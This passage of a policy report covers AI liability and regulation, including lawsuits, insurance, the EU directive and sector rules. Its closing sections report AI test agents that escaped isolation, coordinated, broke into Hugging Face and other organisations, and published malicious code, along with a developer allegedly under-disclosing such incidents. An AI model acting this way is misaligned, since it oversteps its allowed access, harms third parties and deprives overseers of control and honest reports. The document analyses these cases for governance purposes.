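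In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She was willing to treat the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

This only gave Garcia the chance to prove her case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit and several other families' suits on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, so other courts are free to disagree with it. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that settlements would slow the law's development in this way. Cases that do not settle can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment.

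OpenAI faces many more suits, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several of them. Matt and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denies this and attributes his death at least partly to his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families with similar claims had taken their cases to a San Francisco court by early December.

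State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed its suit in June 2026, with ten claims that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks*, 2026). On 14 October eight more states announced suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These states mostly complain that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice.

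The suicide and medical-advice cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but neither they nor Garcia shows whether courts can make developers pay for catastrophic harm. In these cases, the person who died had used the chatbot, the conversation records what it wrote, and OpenAI or Google can afford to compensate a family. The states' suits over children don't show this either, because they concern a consumer product in everyday use.

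The suits over violence against other people are closer to the hospital case. In the Florida shooting litigation, OpenAI argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026) reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' revised claims too. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. A ruling in either case could show how far a criminal's choice protects a developer from liability. It would be less informative about an attack with thousands of victims, where judges might worry more about the size of the damages.

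### Claims from the agent incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face would make a much easier negligence case than the hospital attack. OpenAI ran the agents itself, no outside criminal was involved, and there are detailed records of what the agents did. But the direct loss seems small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued.

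Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first suit on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court to bar those agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make OpenAI change its development practices. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group says the incident harmed it because it had to spend time educating regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The claimed harm is indirect, but California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a 2023 case about unfair business practices.

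State attorneys general don't need to have suffered a loss themselves to sue. By early August, 15 of them had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling him to preserve all documents that might be relevant to the attack (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They also wanted OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The letter keeps evidence available for a later case but does not establish fault.

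California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal wrong against a whole community. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

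Bonta also calls the attack entirely foreseeable, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the court agrees, victims will have useful evidence in developers' warnings about their own technology. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

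The public nuisance claim is more relevant to catastrophic risk, because the state can ask a judge to end a danger before it causes serious loss. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and internet users. If he wins, a single judge may have to decide how a frontier developer should isolate and monitor its models. The AI Frontiers essay raises concerns about cases like this, in which judges without deep technical knowledge shape how companies develop AI. Courts also disagree about how far public nuisance extends. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected its use against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

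Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a violation meant one of the 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. A court could instead count every misleading statement, as California courts did when they ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million in a case about surgical mesh. The penalties would go to the government, but Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and return any money it improperly obtained.

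### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose every legal question went the victims' way. A company still cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster has a yearly probability p and causes harm H, and the company's assets are A, then the company expects to pay at most

p × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $1 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion expects to pay at most $100 million of this.

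| Possible disaster | Yearly chance | Expected harm per year | Most that a $100 billion company expects to pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 1 in 200 | $250 million | $250 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 million |

If a precaution costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of the $1 trillion disaster, it saves society $500 million a year in expected harm. But it saves the company only $50 million, so a company that cared only about its legal bills would not buy it.

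The real payment would probably be even smaller than the table shows, because the table assumes that victims always win and that the company keeps its value after the disaster. Much of an AI company's value comes from investors' expectation of future profits, which a catastrophe would destroy. A richer company has more to lose, but a company worth $1 trillion would still treat a $10 trillion disaster as if it did only $1 trillion in damage.

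Because of the asset limit, the threat of a lawsuit gives executives little extra reason to avoid the largest harms. They will not necessarily be reckless, since they also have their reputations, their consciences and their own safety to consider.

Van der Merwe and colleagues add that liability has a weakness even when a company can pay, because its effect depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. If several developers have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger will be the most eager to release. The researchers think this is a strong reason to require certain precautions of every developer, whatever it believes about its own model.

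### Strict liability and punitive damages

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm its model causes, no matter how careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI if they see the technology as socially useful. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to an object once it has left the maker's control. The rule would therefore be hard to use against the developer of an open-weight model, though perhaps not against a company that runs the model on its own servers.

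A legislature could act instead. AI Frontiers' essay describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would make a developer liable when its model injures non-users, if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally. Courts would presume that the model had the required mental state. This rule fits an agent that attacks a hospital on its own better than a model that helps a human attacker. A strict rule also removes a company's reason to avoid research that could incriminate it, because victims no longer need to prove what the company knew. But it does not give the company more money to pay damages, and it could discourage companies from building useful models whose benefits go mostly to other people.

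Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way around the asset limit. In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss, so that the company would pay for that risk while it still had the money.

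In the $1 trillion example, the company escapes $900 million of the expected yearly loss. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing a minor incident that leads to a successful lawsuit. Punitive damages of $18 billion per incident would make up the difference, since a twentieth of $18 billion is $900 million. Because the company can pay at most $100 billion, this method works only if the yearly chance of a minor incident is at least 0.9%, about nine times the chance of the disaster. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have no earlier case in which to award the damages.

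The attacks of 2026 suggest that some dangers do give such warnings. However, a judge would need a credible estimate of how close each incident came to disaster, and expert witnesses would disagree widely. American constitutional law is an even bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A victim with a $1 million loss might therefore get about $9 million in punitive damages, instead of the $18 billion given by the calculation. A statute could authorise larger awards, but courts might apply the same limit to them.

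### Insurance and the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay every year for a distant risk. An insurer that expected to pay for disasters would inspect developers, charge careless ones more and perhaps refuse to cover the worst. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums could influence companies more reliably than the possibility of a lawsuit, but they note doubts about how well insurers supervise their customers. They also warn that insurers might be unable to cover such uncertain and unprecedented risks.

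Some insurers had become more cautious about AI by the end of 2025. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that the large American insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, by contrast, began to cover companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes.

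Insurers can predict their yearly losses from house fires quite well because fires in different cities are mostly independent. Frontier models worry them in particular because a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. All American property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion in capital, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and car accidents.

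For that reason some people look to how the United States covers nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of each large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that amount, the operators of all the other reactors contribute too, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

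A shared pool is attractive for AI because it would give each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But more than 90 American reactors contribute to the nuclear pool, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Five developers would have to contribute over $3 billion each to match the nuclear pool, and the total would still cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

A public backstop could compensate the other victims, but by itself it would not make developers more careful, and a cap on their liability would make them less careful. The government could charge each developer a fee that reflected its risk, if it could measure that risk. Nuclear operators need a licence as well as insurance, and federal inspectors visit their reactors, so the nuclear scheme does not show that insurance can replace rules that apply before an accident.

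### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

American courts are still debating whether software counts as a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove carelessness.

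The directive makes that proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can then try to disprove this. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so a developer whose defective model helped a criminal cause a death would still be fully liable.

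But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. The hospital network could not claim. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it supplied the product. Member states may restrict this defence, but it could be important for frontier models, whose developers regularly find abilities they did not expect. The directive does not cap damages, but a company cannot pay more than it has.

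| Loss in the hospital attack | American negligence law | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' deaths and injuries | Yes, if the developer was careless and the court holds it responsible for the criminal's misuse | Yes, if the model is a defective product and the misuse does not break the chain | Yes, if the model was defective |
| Hospitals' ruined data | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
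| Hospitals' lost income without damage to property | Usually no | Usually no | No |
| Other businesses' lost income | Usually no | Usually no | No |

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Companies and public bodies could have used it as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hospital network in the EU therefore has to rely on national negligence law, which differs between member states.

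### Shields for developers that follow the rules

Some legislators want to protect developers who meet certain conditions from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, offered legal protection to developers that complied with standards written by third parties. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of the same year would protect developers from some claims over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published technical documents about their models.

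A liability shield gives companies certainty, which smaller ones especially need because they cannot afford a long lawsuit in every state. It can also persuade companies to accept inspections they would otherwise resist. And it seems unfair to make a company follow detailed safety rules and then let a jury decide in hindsight that the rules were too weak.

But a shield removes a company's financial reward for doing more than the standard requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that safety practices would stop improving while researchers still know little about making AI safe. They think a broad, unconditional shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts, would be a mistake for frontier developers. Without a shield, courts treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care but can still find that a reasonable company would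 have done more.

The case for shielding developers from liability when they meet a safety standard depends on how good the standard is. Aviation regulators can draw on evidence from decades of crashes, while most frontier developers' safety frameworks omit basic commitments such as a defined limit on acceptable risk. Granting a company immunity for following its own framework would greatly benefit the company but leave everyone else worse off.

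In 1986, the United States limited lawsuits against manufacturers of childhood vaccines and created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by the vaccines. A liability shield for AI developers could include a similar fund. This would be fairer than a shield alone, because companies would gain legal certainty without leaving victims to bear the losses. Like an insurer, the fund would have difficulty paying claims if a single event injured millions of people.

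### What a decisive case would look like

A small case could resolve several of the legal questions. Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to attack one clinic, and a patient dies. The developer's records show that the model wrote the important part of the program, and experts agree that the criminal could not have written it himself. The developer refuses to settle. The jury finds that the developer left out an inexpensive safeguard that its competitors used. A state supreme court upholds the verdict, holding that developers owe a duty to strangers and that a foreseeable crime does not relieve them of it. Lawyers across the country would notice the ruling, although courts in other states could still disagree.

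If a state's courts ruled that a criminal's choice to misuse an AI system always relieves the developer of responsibility, negligence law in that state would cover almost no misuse, and making developers pay for the harm would require a new statute.

Only a case with many victims and damages that threatened the developer's survival would test liability for very large losses. The court would have to decide whether to award the full amount, and the company or its insurers would have to pay it. A small case cannot show whether they could. A company might be able to pay $20 billion, but its accounts already show that it could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

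## Whether rules for sectors and uses reach general-purpose models

If courts cannot make a developer pay for the largest disasters, more depends on the regulators who try to prevent harm in medicine, banking, aviation and other fields. Their powers are considerable. A British bank, for example, needs permission to take deposits, and its regulators can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it, inspect the bank and fine it. They also hold named senior managers personally responsible for particular parts of the business.

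Sector regulation of this kind needs a regulator, an activity that requires a licence, and a firm that is responsible for what happens. It copes well with new technology because the firm stays responsible whatever tools it uses. Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to spot fraudulent payments, and the model starts blocking people's wages. The regulator can order the bank to fix the problem without knowing how the model works, and a bank that can't fix it must stop using the model. A sensible bank will therefore ask the developer for test results before it signs a contract. Sector rules can influence a developer through such contracts even if no regulator supervises it.

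That influence depends on bargaining power. A large bank may get the information it wants, while a small clinic probably has to accept the developer's standard terms. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources than the developer and are worse placed to spot a risk.

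### Where general-purpose models escape

People can use a general-purpose model for medical advice without its developer coming under medical regulation. In Britain and the United States, software generally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A start-up that sells a program for reading X-rays therefore has to satisfy the regulator. A company that sells a chatbot for general use and tells people not to rely on it for diagnosis usually does not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

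A defect in a general-purpose model can also affect every sector at once. If an update makes a model too likely to follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads, then a bank, a hospital and a law firm that use it all acquire the same weakness on the same day. Each regulator sees a few odd incidents in its own field and may blame them on one firm's carelessness. The developer may be the only one able to see the pattern. A regulator that finds the cause can tell the firms it oversees to stop using the model, but usually can't make the developer withdraw the update everywhere.

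Some harm falls outside every regulated sector. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were not providing medical care, financial services or air transport. Hugging Face does not need a licence to host AI models, so banking and medical regulators had no reason to be watching either company.

Regulators of activities found across the economy, such as the handling of personal data, are better able to reach general-purpose models than sector regulators are. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. Older law can therefore stop a general-purpose model, but the authority acted over privacy and the lack of age checks. It would not have had the same grounds to act against a model that could write excellent attack software without misusing personal data.

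### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has tried harder than most countries to make this system work for AI. In 2023 the government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says the government chose this approach to be flexible and agile and to encourage innovation. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have remits that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it.

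The principles gave these regulators no new powers, so a regulator can require an AI system to be safe only where Parliament has already given it authority over the firm or the activity.

The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In October 2025 a witness told the Joint Committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the consultation on the promised bill was reportedly late. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In a June 2026 debate, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, was still asking ministers for their assessment of the case for a cross-sector bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Members of Parliament have introduced their own bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security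 Bill, but these seldom become law without the government's support.

### The Joint Committee's report and the government's answer

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) concludes that existing British law is not sufficient to protect human rights from AI. It explains that the law applies to AI mainly when somebody puts a system to use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block a dangerous one. The committee also called the law fragmented and hard to navigate. It began its inquiry in July 2025, took more than 70 written submissions, held ten sets of hearings and published its report on 14 September 2026.

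The Information Commissioner's Office, one of the main regulators, was less worried. The Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The Office may well be right about privacy. Data protection law covers any organisation that handles personal data, including developers, so the Office has a wider reach than most sector regulators.

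*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations. The committee wants an AI Bill that bans some uses, requires advance approval for others, and makes everyone in the supply chain take precautions that match their role and the seriousness of the risk. It also wants a single, independent AI regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing.

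Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, doubt in *AI & Human Rights* that one body could understand AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. This would be a strong objection to replacing the medical regulator, but it is a weaker one to a body that supervises developers and leaves hospitals to their existing inspectors, because a developer's work is much the same whichever sector buys the model.

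Most of the committee's examples are everyday abuses: sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, workers wrongly flagged for discipline, and face scanning in public places. In each case, the law could hold the person or organisation using the system responsible, so the committee's report is better evidence about discrimination and privacy than about catastrophe. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is more useful on severe risks. It concludes that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and lists ten gaps, including missing definitions of acceptable risk, no compulsory incident reports, no power to halt a model, and inadequate redress. By its account, British law falls short in preventing, detecting, stopping and compensating for harm from frontier models.

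The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, came nearer to an answer on 30 November, when he appeared before another parliamentary committee. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for international agreement on four guardrails:

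- people keep control of AI systems, and can tell when one is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and work with the AI Security Institute. His guardrails cover much of what the business committee found missing. But he proposed pursuing them through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, and through requests to companies. The statement does not commit the government to passing a British law.

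### A count of American AI documents

The United States also relies heavily on sector regulators. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares what federal documents about AI cover with where experts think the dangers lie.

The study covered 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, and they include bills that never passed. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 14 sectors and 24 types of risk, giving 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention, and 3 for a clear description of specific measures. The larger project behind the study had chosen this model after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents.

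The vulnerability ratings came from a separate survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1, "not at all vulnerable", to 5, "extremely vulnerable".

For each pair of sector and risk, Hung and colleagues then calculated

divergence = (v − 1)/4 − s,

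where v is the experts' rating and s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate a sector 5 for some risk, and 20% of the documents on that risk mention it, the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A second version of the score also takes account of how detailed the documents are.

Finance had the largest divergence on the simpler measure. Finance and healthcare scored highest on the measure that includes detail. Experts gave finance a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mentioned it.

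| Sector | Documents that mention it, out of 684 | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 |
| Scientific services | 392 | 161 |
| Information | 310 | 139 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 |

Coverage of the risks was uneven too. Security weaknesses in AI systems were mentioned in 332 documents, 73 of which described specific measures. Only 38 mentioned AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, and ten of those described specific measures. Nine mentioned dangers from several AI agents interacting, and one of those described specific measures. Six months after the last of these documents, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

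As Hung and colleagues say, their study cannot show that American banks or hospitals are poorly protected. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. Since 2022, for example, American banks have had to tell their regulator about a serious computer security incident within 36 hours. The rule applies to an attack by an AI agent, but a search for AI documents would probably miss it. The Food and Drug Administration has likewise authorised over a thousand medical devices that use AI, under a law that mostly dates from 1976. One reason few AI documents cover finance may be that it already has so many rules.

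The count also gives a failed bill the same weight as a statute and covers only the federal government. An appendix swaps the descriptions of two risks, fraud and cyberattacks, so the figures for those two may be unreliable. The shortage of material on interacting agents is more informative than the ranking of finance, because the study could not have missed a large body of older law on interacting agents when none exists.

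### Banks and models that find software flaws

Banking is probably the best case for sector regulation. British banks must set a limit on how long a disruption to each important service can be tolerated, and since March 2025 they have had to show that they can stay within it. The Bank of England also oversees exercises in which professional testers attack a bank's live systems using real attackers' methods. These rules apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI system.

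AI models that find software flaws make a bank regulator's job harder. A bank that takes three weeks to test and install a patch runs a modest risk if attackers need months to exploit the flaw, but a serious one if a model lets them do it in a day. The regulator can insist on faster patching, better backups and more frequent exercises. But it can't make an AI developer delay a model's release until banks have patched their systems, or make the developer give banks early access.

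In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned of risks from frontier models, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation to test new ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Bailey heads one of the world's most powerful sector regulators, but his powers over banks do not let him secure that cooperation.

Financial regulators have some authority over the technology companies that banks depend on. In Britain, the Treasury can designate companies as "critical third parties", which allows financial regulators to supervise their services to banks. The EU has a similar scheme. Its first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If banks came to depend on a frontier developer, the authorities could designate it too. But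 regulators would then supervise only the service it sells to banks, which would not stop criminals from using the same model to attack a bank.

Sector rules can limit the damage from an attack on a bank, but they don't make attacks rarer. Limiting the damage may be enough for well-funded banks under close supervision. It is less likely to be enough for a water company or a local hospital, which faces the same attackers with much less money.

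### Synthetic DNA

There is a better opportunity to stop a biological attack early. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialist suppliers. These suppliers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The checks don't depend on which AI model, if any, helped the customer, so a law could usefully require every supplier to carry them out.

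Governments have been slow to impose such a duty. Under the American framework of 2024, scientists with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders, but a supplier with other customers could ignore it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Older laws restrict who may possess or export the genetic material of certain pathogens, but they do not generally require suppliers to check every order.

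Many large suppliers screen DNA orders voluntarily. This helps, but a determined attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen carefully. In a test that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so a good law would have to cover the makers of those machines too.

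AI can also make screening less effective. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that existing screening software missed many of them. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

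Suppose a model's safeguards stop 60% of would-be attackers and screening of DNA orders stops 90% of the rest, so 4% get through both. If the model can also help those who get past its safeguards disguise their orders, and screening then stops only half of them, 20% get through. Screening would still be well worth having, but its value would depend partly on what the model could do.

### The argument about regulatory debt

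Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want Congress to create an expert technology agency, think relying on old rules makes the underlying problem worse. They say a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries. The term is based on "technical debt", which programmers build up when they take shortcuts to finish a product and so make every later change more difficult.

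The main example is US privacy law. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed general principles for computerised records, including a ban on secret databases and a right for people to correct their own records. The next year Congress applied these principles to federal agencies but not to companies. After that it mostly passed privacy laws in response to particular scandals. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained the rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. When companies began to collect personal data on the internet, the United States had no general privacy law to apply to them.

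Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same habit in the government's use of export controls against Anthropic. They also use the idea to argue against Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. They say FINRA works because it enforces federal securities law under a government agency's supervision, and that AI has no such law or agency.

A related proposal would organise the law around the interests that AI can harm. In Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar observes that American rules mostly address particular technologies, as the 2025 law on intimate deepfakes does. The scholar would instead start from privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and derive duties for everyone who can affect them. This would reduce the gaps between sectors, but a legislature would still have to decide what "safety" requires of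 a company training a model.

The best reply to Ramzanali and Lenhart is that sector rules cover steps an attacker can't avoid. Even with a better model, someone making a pathogen still needs DNA, and a thief still has to get stolen money past a bank's checks.

This reply is convincing for biology but much less so for computer attacks. An agent can go from its developer's servers to a victim's without passing through any licensed firm, and the victim may have no sector regulator either. The reply also depends on somebody guarding the step. Banks have had to check their customers for decades, but many DNA suppliers still don't have to. A rule requiring them to do so would satisfy both sides, because it would reduce the debt and strengthen a sector defence.

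### What evidence would settle it

Governments could test DNA suppliers regularly with disguised orders, including some designed with the newest AI models. If almost every supplier refused them, including the cheapest ones abroad, there would be less need to restrict the biological knowledge in models. If orders designed with AI got through much more often than the other test orders, a country would need controls on models as well.

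For cyberattacks, it is useful to compare how long banks, hospitals and utilities take to repair a newly discovered flaw with how long the best available model takes to exploit it. Regulators could collect repair times from the firms they supervise, but measuring how fast models exploit flaws requires access to the models. If repairs were consistently faster, sector regulators could reasonably claim to have the risk of cyberattacks under control.

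Investigators could also check, for each known incident of 2026, whether a regulator already had authority over a company that could have stopped it. The more than 80 incidents alleged in California's suit against OpenAI would be a good place to start. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on sector rules, but it is one case, and investigators would need to know whether the others happened the same way.

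## Whether laws apply before a model is released

Product law usually applies once a company puts its product on the market. A car maker can crash prototypes on its own track and needs approval only when it wants to sell the car. This timing works because a prototype on a closed track endangers almost nobody outside the company. The law generally applies earlier when development itself can hurt outsiders. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new medicine to volunteers, and a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses has to contain them even if it never sells anything.

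A frontier model that can attack computers could do harm before it is released. Its developer trains and tests it for months and often uses it inside the company in the meantime. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Companies can also use models to help build the next ones. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it claimed in *Research acceleration* to have one. By this it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A developer could get much of the benefit of such a system without selling it.

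### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

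Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during tests, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three unnamed organisations. It had reviewed more than 141,000 tests, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. The models were meant to work in a simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, gave them real internet access. Anthropic denies that Claude escaped or deliberately tried to escape.

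These incidents dated back to April, so at least one break-in went undisclosed for at least three months. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published malicious code that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, Reuters reported.

LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had announced similar failures of their own by 24 August. According to Punto Informatico, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of digital policy, also named Google DeepMind when she spoke to the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October. Her list included independent organisations that evaluate models. A law that covers only developers would therefore not cover some of the organisations that run the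 riskiest tests.

Much of this information came from the companies' own statements, which may be incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI has publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents it described to investigators.

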